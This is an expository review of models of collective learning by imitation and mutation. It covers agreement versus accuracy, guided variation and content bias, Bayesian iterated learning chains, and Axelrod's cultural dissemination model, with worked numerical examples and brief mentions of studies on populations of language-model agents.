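# Collective learning by imitation and mutation: when populations of agents approach a fixed truth

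## The parts of a collective learning model

In collective learning, members of a group change their beliefs by learning from one another and by finding things out for themselves. Researchers study this with models in which many simple agents hold beliefs, copy beliefs from each other and occasionally change them in some other way. They compare the agents' beliefs with a fixed correct answer. The agents may stand for scientists, employees, robots or language models. Researchers want to learn when such a population approaches the correct answer and when it settles on something else.

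Take ten agents and five yes-or-no questions, and suppose the correct answer is yes every time. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the correct answers form the string 11111. Five of the agents have one answer wrong each, and each of them a different one:

01111, 10111, 11011, 11101, 11110

The other five have only two answers right:

11000, 01100, 00110, 00011, 10001

In this example, the truth is the string 11111. The modeller sets it, and it stays the same whatever the agents believe. Each agent's own string is its belief state. Belief states change through a copying rule, which determines whom an agent copies and how much, and a mutation rule. A mutation is any change in a belief state that does not come from another agent's belief, whether a random error or a correction made after checking the evidence. A network determines which agents can see each other's beliefs. The model also specifies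 whether agents update all at once or one or two at a time.

Depending on the copying rule, an agent may copy another's whole string or just one answer. *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving* (2019) describes a search procedure in which an agent compares its string with that of the current best agent, picks at random one of the places where the two differ, and flips its own bit there. This makes the two strings more alike, but it may not improve the copier's string. For example, if 10001 copies the first answer of 01111, it loses one of its two correct answers.

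Agents cannot see the truth, so a rule that favours good models has to use a measure of success that the agents can observe. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026) simulate microrobots in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*. Each robot has a policy (the parameters that govern how it moves) and a memory of its recent behaviour, from which it computes a reward R. When robots i and n meet, i becomes the teacher with probability ½(1 + tanh[k(R_i − R_n)]), where the constant k sets how strongly the difference in reward affects the choice. The two robots are equally likely to teach if their rewards are equal, and the one with the higher reward nearly always teaches if the difference is large. The student replaces its own policy and memory with the teacher's. Small random changes to the policies keep some variety in the population, without which there would soon be nothing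 left to choose between.

The order in which agents update can change the outcome. If two agents hold 0 and 1 and copy each other simultaneously, they swap answers at every step and never agree. If they take turns, they agree after one step. Timing also determines how often agents copy each other relative to how often they learn from evidence. In the simulations of *The Impact of Network Connectivity on Collective Learning* (2021), 100 agents learn about 100 propositions. At each time step, every agent has the same probability r of revising its belief from evidence, and one randomly chosen linked pair combine their beliefs. For each pair that combine beliefs, about one agent learns from evidence when r = 0.01 and about fifty do when r = 0.5.

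### Belief states and distance from the truth

The simplest belief state is a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability or a rescaled estimate of a weight. The truth is then a number T, and an agent with opinion x_i stands at a distance |T − x_i| from it, the measure that Douven and Kelp (2011), in *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics*, use. For a whole population of n agents, Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, whose agents average the opinions close to their own while some of them also feel a pull toward the truth, use the truth deviation:

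D = √[ (1/n) Σ (T − x_i)² ]

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. With T = 0.7, the opinions 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean distance of 0.1 from the truth, and so do the opinions 0.7 and 0.9. But the truth deviation is 0.1 for the first pair and about 0.14 for the second.

The usual measure of distance between two strings of bits is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which they differ. The agent with 01111 is at distance 1 from the truth and the agent with 11000 is at distance 3. Bits can also encode whole theories instead of lists of answers, as they do in Riegler and Douven's *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III* (2009). With two sentences, A and B, four situations are possible: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. A theory is then a string of four bits, with a 1 for each situation it leaves open. "Not A" leaves open the last two and becomes 0011, while "if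 A, then not B" rules out only the first and becomes 0111, so the two theories are at distance 1. With four sentences there are sixteen situations and 65,536 theories, and the modeller picks one theory as the truth.

The third form is a list of traits. Each place in the list represents a feature, such as language or religion, and holds one of several possible traits. The best-known example is Robert Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination, in which agents copy neighbours who are already similar to them. Distance is again the number of places that differ. Axelrod's original model has no correct list, so anyone who wants to measure accuracy has to add one. The number of possible traits affects how well agreement indicates accuracy, because two agents who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must agree with each other, while two who are wrong about a question with ten options can give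 different answers.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agents can agree without having learned the truth. The ten agents above show how much measures of success can differ. Agreement is the share of questions on which two randomly drawn agents give the same answer. Average accuracy is the share of all agents' answers that are correct. The other two measures are the accuracy of the best agent and the accuracy of the majority answer to each question. The table gives all four at the start and after three different rounds of copying.

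| | Agreement | Average accuracy | Best agent | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 47% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone copies 01111 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone copies 11000 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone adopts the majority answer to each question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the start, no agent has all five answers right, but the agents make errors on different questions. Six agents out of ten answer each question correctly, so the majority is right on all five. When everyone copies 01111, average accuracy rises by twenty percentage points, but the correct answer to the first question disappears from the population. Only a mutation can restore it, not further copying.

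If everyone copies one agent picked at random, average accuracy is as likely to end at 80% as at 40%, so its expected value stays at 60%, where it began. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports the same result for agents who answer in sequence and imitate fully. Imitation leaves their average accuracy unchanged, but the majority loses its advantage over a single agent. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List gives the example of agents who are each right with probability 0.54. If 101 such agents judge independently, their majority is right about 79% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the group grows (Condorcet's jury theorem). If all 101 copy the same agent, the majority is right only 54% of the time.

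For numerical opinions, the median replaces the majority answer. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that it is the one value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. They cite the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on a fair in rural England, where some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds and the median guess was 1,207, an error of 0.75%, while the average individual was much further off.

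Moving toward the average opinion works differently from taking over somebody's belief whole. If x̄ is the mean opinion and V the variance of the opinions, then

D² = (T − x̄)² + V

When all agents adopt the mean, V drops to zero and x̄ does not change. With T = 0.7 and opinions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the truth deviation is 0.3. After averaging, everyone holds 0.5 and the truth deviation falls to 0.2. The typical agent is now closer to the truth, but the mean opinion is no closer, and the two best agents, who were off by 0.1, are now off by 0.2.

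Experimenters who want to measure false agreement need a problem with a known solution. They also have to decide what counts as agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports full consensus in 24% to 57% of human groups working on a logic puzzle, depending on the rule for scoring members' answers. How long false agreement lasts also matters. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), an experiment with people, tracks "misinformed consensus", in which a group clusters around a wrong estimate. In each of three conditions, about half the groups fell into it at least once, but groups under one kind of added noise spent 21.7% of their rounds in it, compared with 10.0% for groups under another kind.

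### What it means to track the truth

A population can also reach the truth by luck. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes populations of language-model agents that exchange views on true and false claims. Agents running on two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, drifted toward belief at almost the same rate whether the claim was true or false, and they reached a confident consensus on false claims in every network. Their agreement on the true claims is therefore not evidence of learning. Agents running on a model with 3 billion parameters rejected the false claims, but this is not good evidence of learning either, because they drifted toward disbelief in general and ended with a credence below 0.5 on the true claim too.

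A population tracks the truth if it would end near the truth wherever the truth lay. List takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that to know a proposition, one must be such that one would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. List turns these conditions into two probabilities. Positive reliability is the chance of believing the proposition given that it is true, and negative reliability is the chance of not believing it given that it is false. A population that always ends at "yes" has a positive reliability of 1 and a negative reliability of 0.

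Dietrich and List include the same requirement in their theorems. In the strict version, each agent must have a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value, and a better than even chance of not underestimating it, "regardless of the situation". The median of a large group of independent agents of equal ability is then almost certain to be right. They regard the strict condition as very unrealistic, since evidence sometimes misleads everybody at once. If agents merely tend to be competent, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability typically stays below some limit less than 1.

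A simulation can test whether a population tracks the truth by changing the truth and running the model again. Hegselmann and Krause do this when they place T nearer the centre or nearer the extreme of the opinion space. Suppose the truth for the ten agents changes to 00000 but their starting strings stay the same. If everyone adopts the majority answer, the population again ends at 11111, which is now wrong about everything. But if the agents got their first answers by observing the world, a different truth would have given them different starting strings, and copying the majority would have pooled real evidence. Whether a population that only copies can track the truth therefore depends on where its initial beliefs came from.

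### One fixed truth

All this assumes a single correct answer that does not depend on what anyone believes. Many questions have one, such as the weight of an ox, the side effects of a drug, or the best setting for a robot once its designer has chosen the target. In other cases, the truth may change while the agents are learning, so that old evidence becomes outdated. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (2011) studies this case. Beliefs may also make themselves true, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. And many matters have no correct answer. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) defines an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to an objectively true statement, and much of the research it reviews accordingly deals with consensus and polarization rather than accuracy.

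A more basic objection is philosophical. In *Truth isn't correspondence with the facts*, Giladi defends Jürgen Habermas's view that inquiry into truth is an unending attempt to reach agreement through open, honest and uncoerced communication. If truth were nothing more than this kind of agreement, a population that had reached it could not be wrong, and the distance between consensus and T would have no meaning.

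Hegselmann and Krause, who cite Habermas's 1973 essay on theories of truth, keep truth and acceptance apart. They study the chances that the truth will be "found and broadly accepted" when only some people look for it, and that question makes sense only if acceptance does not create the truth. Their model is also open to the objection that T appears in the equation by which agents revise their opinions, as though they already knew the answer. Douven and Kelp, who refer readers to Hegselmann and Krause's own discussion of the point, reply that the agents do not know T. The agents receive information from the world that gives some indication of T, and the equation, on this account, captures the effect of that information on their beliefs without describing how they evaluate it. This reply seems to justify using T as a shorthand for evidence, but it leaves open whether real evidence points so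 reliably to the truth.

### Where the models came from

Social psychologists wrote some of the earliest models of this family in the 1950s to explain how influence spreads in small groups. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave consensus theory its standard form in 1974. In his model, agents on a network each start with a probability distribution over the possible states of the world and repeatedly average it with those of their neighbours. According to the survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), two groups of researchers independently added the restriction in 2000 that agents average only with others whose opinions are similar to their own. Physicists have treated opinions like the spins of a magnet since the 1970s, according to Starnini and colleagues. In organisation studies, James March published a model in 1991 in which employees and the official code of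 their firm learn from each other about a fixed outside reality. Philosophers of science took up such simulations to study how communication among scientists affects what a research community comes to believe.

The word "mutation" comes from biology by way of the study of cultural evolution. In *Convergence of knowledge in a cultural evolution model with population structure* (2019), individual learning adds novelty to knowledge, as genetic mutation does to species, and copying can then spread it. The analogy is loose in one respect, since a learner with evidence can move a belief toward the truth, whereas genes mutate regardless of what would be useful.

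## What mutation adds to copying: evidence, chance and the learner's own bias

The simplest copying rule ignores success. At each step, one agent picks another at random and copies its answer to a question. If a share *a* of the agents have the right answer, the step turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability (1 − *a*)*a*, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *a*(1 − *a*). These are equal, so accuracy is as likely to rise as to fall, and its expected value never changes. Such copying is neutral in the biologists' sense that no variant has an advantage. *Neutral evolution* (2011) uses this idea as a null model of language change.

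In any single run, though, accuracy rises and falls at random until all agents agree, after which copying has no effect. The final accuracy is either 1 or 0, and its expected value is still a(0), so the consensus is true with probability a(0). In the example of the ten agents and five questions, six agents were right about each question. If they copy one answer at a time, each question has a 60% chance of ending in a correct consensus. The chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and every agent then holds 11111, a string that no agent held at the start. Copying can therefore combine existing answers in a new way, but if no agent has the right answer to a question, a stays at 0.

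*Convergence of knowledge in a cultural evolution model with population structure* establishes conditions under which a population without individual learning will, with high probability, converge on one shared way of classifying experience, though not necessarily a good one.

Private knowledge of the truth may not help if nobody voices it. *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models agents who all know the truth but see only the opinions that others express. An agent changes its expressed opinion only if the change increases neither its disagreement with its neighbours nor its distance from the truth. When everyone expresses the same false opinion, the first agent to deviate would disagree with all its neighbours, so no one deviates. Luo and colleagues prove that no network guarantees a consensus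 on the truth if no one expresses it at the start.

### Adding evidence

Now let agents sometimes check the facts. At each time step, a share μ of the agents re-examine the question, drop their old answer and arrive at the right one with probability q. The others copy at random, which leaves their expected accuracy at a(t). Expected accuracy in the next step is therefore (1 − μ)a(t) + μq, or

a(t+1) = a(t) + μ(q − a(t))

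Each step closes a fraction μ of the gap between a and q, so that after t steps

a(t) = q − (q − a(0))(1 − μ)^t

Suppose half the agents are right at first, 5% of agents check at each step, and an agent who checks is right 80% of the time. Under neutral copying, the expected accuracy after 20 steps is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.69. It keeps rising toward 0.8 but never exceeds it. More frequent checking speeds the rise but doesn't change the limit. In the long run, a population that copies neutrally is no more accurate than its members would be by checking for themselves.

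Accuracy can also fall below its starting level. A population that begins at 0.9 falls toward 0.8, because agents who check discard answers that were more likely to be right than their own findings. Blind mutation pulls accuracy toward one half on a yes-or-no question, where it amounts to q = 0.5, and toward one tenth when there are ten possible answers.

The equation gives the average over many runs, but what a single run looks like depends on how often agents check. If mutations are very rare, copying removes each disagreement before the next one arises. The population is then nearly unanimous almost all the time, with the right answer about 80% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. If agents check often, about 80% of them are right at any given moment, so average accuracy is the same, but in a large population the majority answer is almost always correct.

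The ceiling depends on two assumptions: agents copy without regard to success, and an agent who checks ignores everything it believed before. Copying by score relaxes the first, and combining new evidence with inherited beliefs relaxes the second.

### Changing a variant or choosing between variants

Researchers on cultural evolution call the process in the equation guided variation. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture, modelled it in 1985. As Acerbi and Mesoudi describe it in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015), individuals alter what they have learned in a non-random direction, through trial and error or reasoning, and others then copy without preferring any version. If everyone alters what they learn in the same direction, the population soon converges on the version that individuals favour.

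Boyd and Richerson contrasted guided variation with direct bias, later renamed content bias, in which individuals compare the variants around them and preferentially adopt some. This makes some variants more common without changing the variants themselves. If the right answer has an advantage s when compared with a wrong one, accuracy a grows by s·a(1 − a) per step. This growth is fastest when the population is evenly divided and stops when everyone agrees, even if everyone is wrong. Guided mutation doesn't need existing variation, so it still adds μq when a = 0.

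*Convergence of knowledge in a cultural evolution model with population structure* gives an example of how evidence can influence which variant people choose. Four people each think the Earth is either flat or round, and each judges the others' credibility by how well their views fit his or her own experience. Someone who has only looked at the horizon, where a round Earth also looks flat, finds all four equally credible. Two others, who have seen evidence that the Earth is round, give no credibility to the person who has had the same experience and still believes it is flat.

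The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected to this emphasis on choosing. People who retell *Cinderella* hardly ever repeat it word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother survive. Sperber argued that each narrator rebuilds the story, and that narrators with similar minds tend to rebuild it in similar ways. The versions that these changes tend toward are cultural attractors. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that selection-based models have brought progress but leave out how people rebuild ideas as they pass them on. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that people acquire culture less by imitation or teaching than through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, which may not have evolved to reproduce ideas faithfully.

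In both attraction and guided variation, individuals change a variant in a preferred direction. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes the two because guided variation describes learning that improves fitness, whereas changes that converge on an attractor need not improve anything. These changes also differ from random copying errors, because some altered forms are more likely than others. This matters for collective accuracy because a story, a rumour or a medical rule of thumb may converge on the version that people find easiest to remember, whether or not it is true.

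Much of the dispute is about how faithfully people copy. Sperber holds that selection needs a low rate of mutation, and that human transmission cannot achieve one. Adding the two formulas together shows how a high rate can overwhelm selection, even when selection favours the truth just as strongly. Suppose the true answer has a selective advantage of s = 0.2, but people who reconstruct an answer from memory arrive at the true one only 10% of the time. Accuracy then settles at about 91% if 2% of agents reconstruct at each step, but at about 15% if 50% do.

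Acerbi and Mesoudi place selection and attraction on a continuum. Parents choose a baby's name from existing names and pass it on intact, so selection explains most of what happens to names, while attraction explains more about folk tales. They resist a broader usage, which they attribute to Claidière and colleagues, that treats selection as a special case of attraction. Attraction would then mean any directional change in culture. In *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, Mesoudi (2021) again treats the two as separate dynamics that can operate together. Mesoudi expects their balance to vary between domains of culture and warns that historical data may not reveal it, because either dynamic can produce both directional change and stability across cultures.

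There is no longer much doubt that both selection and reconstruction occur. *What are cultural attractors?* reports a consensus that a full account needs both, though it opposes merging them. *Cultural Selection* (2024) argues that explaining how practices become well adapted does not require selection, and that hybrid explanations can draw on both processes. There seems to be no general answer to which process dominates. One useful test for a particular belief is to start a population without it, because reconstruction can bring the belief back and selection cannot.

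### Iterated learning and the pull of the prior

A learner's bias has its clearest effect when the learner's only evidence is what another learner produced. This is the case in iterated learning, a model that the linguist Simon Kirby introduced to study how languages evolve. The first learner sees some data, such as a set of utterances, and forms a hypothesis about the language behind them. It then produces new utterances for the second learner to learn from, and so on down the chain.

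Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if its members reason by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. The prior represents the learner's biases, whatever their origin, and determines how much evidence the learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. The learner combines the prior with the data to get a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. It then picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and produces data from it for the next learner.

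Take two hypotheses, A and B, and let A be the truth. All learners have a prior of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Each learner passes on a single signal, "a" if it holds A and "b" if it holds B, but sends the wrong signal 10% of the time. A learner who receives "a" calculates the posterior probability of A as

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

A learner who receives "b" gives A a probability of about 0.03. If the teacher holds A, the pupil therefore ends up with A with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.63. If the teacher holds B, that probability is about 0.09. So A is lost in about 37% of the lessons that start from it, and B in about 9%. Because A is four times as likely to be lost, the chain holds A one fifth of the time in the long run, which is exactly A's prior probability.

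The table shows the probability that a learner believes the truth when the first teacher certainly does. In the second row, teachers send the wrong signal only 1% of the time.

| Learners after the first teacher | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal 10% of the time | 63% | 43% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong signal 1% of the time | 95% | 91% | 79% | 63% | 24% |

Clearer signals slow the decline without changing where it ends. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the same holds for any set of hypotheses and any amount of data, as long as the chain can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other. That condition fails if every signal identifies one hypothesis with certainty, because the chain then keeps its first belief forever. Intuitively, the result holds because the prior influences every learner, while the original data enter the chain only once. In the two-hypothesis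 case, the chain follows the guided-mutation equation, with q equal to the prior of 0.2 and μ about 0.47.

The result depends on learners sampling hypotheses from the posterior. If each learner instead adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, the learner in the example with 10% errors believes the signal, errors are equally common in both directions, and the chain spends half its time at A. But if the prior for A is 0.05, B remains more probable even after an "a", so every learner adopts B. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome for such learners depends on both the prior and the information passed on. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found a less direct link between prior and outcome when learners have several teachers.

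People in laboratory experiments have behaved as the sampling theorem predicts. In Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), participants learned a mathematical function from the responses of earlier participants, and the responses moved toward the learners' own biases as they passed along the chain. Iterated learning is therefore useful for measuring bias, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses it to find out what language models assume before they see any data.

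### Fresh evidence and what learners pass on

The chain above loses the truth because nobody after the first teacher observes the world. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) also gave every learner new observations and asked whether knowledge would then accumulate, with each generation keeping what earlier ones achieved and adding to it (the "ratchet" of the title). They found that this depends on what the learners pass on.

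In one version, teachers produce examples from a hypothesis they hold, and learners cannot tell these examples from real observations. Suppose each learner in the two-hypothesis chain receives one signal from its teacher and one from the world, both wrong 10% of the time. In the long run, a learner in this chain has a 57% chance of believing the truth, compared with 63% for a solitary learner with one observation of its own. The teacher's signal partly reflects the prior, but the learner treats it as independent evidence. In their general analysis, Beppu and Griffiths found that learners at the end of such a chain did no better than learners who had only data from the world.

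In the other version, called posterior passing, teachers hand over their whole posterior and learners use it as their prior. The chain in the example starts with odds of 1 to 4 for A. Every "a" from the world multiplies the odds by nine, and every "b" divides them by nine. The probability of A is 0.69 after one "a", 0.95 after two and above 0.99 after three. A false signal cancels one true signal, but true signals are nine times as common. The last learner knows as much as a single learner who had seen all the observations, and the probability of the truth approaches 1 however little each generation sees. The population can exceed the ceiling q because an agent who checks adds to the inherited belief instead of replacing it.

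Beppu and Griffiths also ran chains of people who had to learn a function. Each participant saw data from the environment, and the experimenters varied what the previous participant passed on. According to Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, groups whose members passed on only examples performed no better than single learners, while those whose members passed on their theory of how the function worked eventually learned it correctly.

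Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, disputes the conclusion that accumulating knowledge requires people to communicate beliefs about hypotheses. Bryson argues that if it did, nobody could explain how humans acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs. This objection counts against a universal claim, but not against Beppu and Griffiths's result for the chains they analysed. The learners in those chains cannot favour better teachers or better examples, and a population that can do so could accumulate knowledge without communicating beliefs about hypotheses.

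Real teachers usually pass on something between raw examples and a complete set of probabilities. Whalen and colleagues tested such a case with 927 participants in 45 chains. Participants had to decide which of eight blocks were "blickets", which depended on one feature of a block, a combination of two, or all three, according to the condition. Each participant saw two, four or six blocks tested on a machine that lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for any other block. All but the first in each chain also saw how the previous participant had sorted all eight blocks, but not how certain that person had been.

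Errors fell over the early generations, but the improvement was limited in most conditions. It was less limited when the rule was easy or participants saw more blocks. The models that Whalen and colleagues built for this kind of testimony also improve and then level off. This match is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because they had tuned the models to the responses in the two-block condition. Still, a verdict without its probabilities seems to allow some progress but not steady accumulation.

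In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) calculated how the amount of information passed between learners affects accuracy over generations. The learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each learner makes one observation and passes on its posterior through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. Below about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first. With no information at all, the best the channel can do is give the learner a compromise belief, equivalent to having seen every outcome three times, which one new observation hardly shifts. Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy in many chains fell, recovered and then levelled off. Above 10 bits, chains did almost as well as with perfect transmission. Small differences in how much one learner can pass to the next therefore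 led to large differences in accuracy after twenty generations.

These learners know what their observations imply. The problem is harder when one learner's experience is too short to reveal the rule. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested language-model agents in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. A single agent played eight lives and kept its full history. In a chain, eight agents played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For all six models tested, the chain learned less than the single agent, and after eight generations it had learned only as much as the single agent had after about four lives. The length limit was not the main problem, since 300 characters were enough to state all the rules of a world.

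Liu then varied what the agents received. When each new agent got the complete record of earlier lives, the loss from changing agents vanished. When agents still received only 300 characters, but the writer of each note could consult the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss had been largest. Most of the loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. An observation that is uninformative after one life may answer the question when combined with three others, but by then an earlier writer has left it out. Asking the writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Longer notes helped because they preserved more of the raw observations.

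## Copying neighbours who are already similar: Axelrod's model

Ideas pass most easily between people who already have something in common. Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, built a model on this observation to explain why differences persist even though people become more alike when they interact.

The agents occupy the squares of a grid and never move. Each agent's belief state, which Axelrod calls its culture, is a list of F features, and each feature has one of q possible traits. (This q is unrelated to the success rate q of agents who check the facts.) In the basic case, the grid has 10 × 10 agents, with five features and ten traits, so a culture is a string of five digits. The strings are random at first. The model then repeats two steps:

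1. Pick an agent at random, and pick one of its neighbours to the north, east, south or west.
2. With a probability equal to the share of features on which the two agree, the agent copies the neighbour's trait on one randomly chosen feature on which they differ.

*The Complexity of Cooperation*, the book in which Axelrod reprinted the article, gives an example. An agent with the culture 82330 has a southern neighbour with 67730. They agree on the last two features, so they have a 40% chance of interacting. If they do, the agent's culture becomes 62330, 87330 or 82730, and its similarity to this neighbour rises to 60%. But copying one neighbour can also end contact with another. The agent's western neighbour has 87254, so they agree only on the first feature. If the agent changes to 62330, they have nothing in common and cannot interact until one of them copies a trait from someone else that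 matches the other's.

### Why the copying stops

Neighbours with identical cultures have nothing to copy, and neighbours with no trait in common never interact, so change stops once every pair of neighbours fits one of these descriptions. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* concludes from a mathematical analysis that every run eventually freezes in such a state.

Axelrod counted the regions that remained, where a region is a connected set of agents with the same culture. The median over 100 runs of the basic case was three regions. A single culture took over the whole grid in 14% of the runs, and more than six regions survived in 10%. The table gives the average number of regions for other numbers of features and traits, with ten runs for each combination.

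| | 5 traits per feature | 10 traits | 15 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 1.0 | 3.2 | 20.0 |
| 10 features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 15 features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The number of regions rises with the number of traits per feature (q) and falls with the number of features (F), because agents need at least one trait in common to start copying. Two random cultures share at least one trait with probability 1 − (1 − 1/q)^F, which is 41% for five features and ten traits. This probability falls to 29% with fifteen traits and rises to 79% with fifteen features. If each feature has only two traits, as in a list of yes-or-no answers, at most two cultures can survive, because the only string that has nothing in common with 01101 is 10010.

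The number of regions also falls when agents have more neighbours. Averaged over the nine combinations in the table, it was 3.4 with four neighbours, 2.5 with eight and 1.5 with twelve. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) paired agents at random, regardless of location. All ten runs with five features and fifteen traits ended in a single culture, whereas the same combination had left twenty regions on the grid.

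As the territory grew, the number of regions first rose and then fell. With five features and fifteen traits, it rose to about 23 on a 12 × 12 grid, then fell to about six on a 50 × 50 grid and two on a 100 × 100 grid. Axelrod attributes the fall to the longer time large grids take to freeze. Each agent needed about 10,000 turns on a 32 × 32 grid and about 26,000 on a 50 × 50 grid. During that time, traits keep moving around. If one reaches a border and matches a trait on the other side, the agents there can start copying each other, and the border may dissolve.

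Axtell and colleagues reproduced the decline with an independently written program. At first their 20 × 20 grids ended with 9.2 regions on average, compared with Axelrod's 16.3. Their program gave every agent one turn per round, whereas Axelrod's picked agents at random, so some acted several times before others acted once. The difference disappeared when they also picked agents at random. The only relevant field data Axelrod found, on languages in the Solomon Islands, do not fit the model. Islands of less than 100 square miles had one language each, and larger islands had more. Axelrod cites two possible reasons from the study that reported the data, neither of which is in his model: languages tend to diverge on large islands, and large islands have more varied environments.

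### One dominant culture or many fragments

In *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence*, the physicists Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani later varied q and measured the share of the grid that the largest region occupied once the model had frozen. They found a critical value of q below which one culture covers nearly the whole grid and above which all regions stay small, however large the grid is. The largest region's share drops suddenly at the critical value when there are more than two features, but shrinks gradually to zero when there are two.

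For ten features, Castellano and colleagues put the critical value at about 300, while Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, in *Global culture*, put it at about 50. The difference comes mostly from how the starting traits were drawn. Klemm and colleagues made all traits equally likely, as Axelrod had, but Castellano and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, which makes some traits much more common than others. At their critical value of 300, two random agents have the same trait on a feature about once in 61 cases, which is close to the once in 50 at Klemm and colleagues' critical value.

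Because of this transition, Axelrod's finding that large territories have few regions holds only when q is below the critical value. Above it, the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of agents. Lanchier (2012), in *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*, proved part of this for agents in a line. With two features and two traits, the population moves toward a single culture, and when traits sufficiently outnumber features, it freezes into many fragments.

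### Random changes and new topics

Small random changes can disrupt the frozen states. Klemm and colleagues let the model freeze, gave one agent a random trait on one feature, let the model freeze again, and repeated this. The largest region usually grew from one round to the next, until a single culture remained. This happens because a random change can give two incompatible neighbours their first shared trait, after which they can copy each other, as Axelrod (1995) had anticipated in *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model*. But when Klemm and colleagues instead replaced an agent's whole culture with a random one, the population stayed divided if q was above a threshold.

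When mutations arrive continuously, the outcome depends on how often they occur. Copying takes about N ln N steps to eliminate a new trait or spread it to all N agents. For 2,500 agents, this is about 20,000 steps, or eight per agent. If mutations are rarer than one per N ln N steps, the population shares a single culture most of the time, though occasionally a mutation spreads to everyone and changes it. If mutations are more frequent, differences accumulate faster than copying removes them, and no culture dominates. Larger populations need fewer mutations per step to stay divided, because a new trait takes longer to disappear or spread.

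Klemm and colleagues also ran a version without the similarity rule, in which agents always copied the neighbour they had picked. The size of the largest region depended on the mutation rate and the population size in the same way. So the similarity rule can divide a population permanently when there are no mutations, but it has little effect on the size of the largest region once mutations occur.

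Hernández, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2017), in *Robustness of cultural communities in an open-ended Axelrod's model*, modelled how new questions replace settled ones in real debates. Whenever the share of agents with a feature's most common trait passed a threshold, all agents received random traits on that feature. They simulated 1,000 agents, each with six neighbours and ten features, and counted agents as members of the same group if they agreed on at least nine features. With 80 possible traits per feature and thresholds of 80% or more, over 95% of agents stayed in their group from one reset to the next after the first ten resets. Neighbours had less in common on average than in the original model, but the groups survived. If the topics had correct answers, agents would therefore learn about each new topic mainly from those who had agreed with them on earlier ones, whether or not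 their earlier answers were right.

### Adding a truth

The original model contains no truth, since no trait is better than any other. Suppose four agents in a row of six have the culture 11111 and the other two, at one end, have 11112. The border between the two groups moves back and forth at random until it reaches one end of the row, and it is more likely to reach the nearer end. The larger group therefore usually absorbs the smaller one, although its culture is no better. Axelrod concluded that the loss of a rare practice does not show that it had less merit.

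Suppose that one trait of each feature is correct. None of the studies above tests this case, but some consequences follow from the rules. For example, if 2 is the correct answer to the last question in the row of six, the two agents who have it right will lose it about 70% of the time.

Because similarity is mutual, agent A is as likely to copy a given trait from B as B is to copy it from A, provided all agents have the same number of neighbours. When only A is right about a question, A is therefore as likely to adopt B's wrong answer as B is to adopt A's right one. Expected collective accuracy stays at its starting value, as it does under neutral copying. If agents start with random answers and each question has ten options, that value is 10%. On a grid with edges, interior agents have slightly more influence because they have more neighbours, but they are no more likely to be right.

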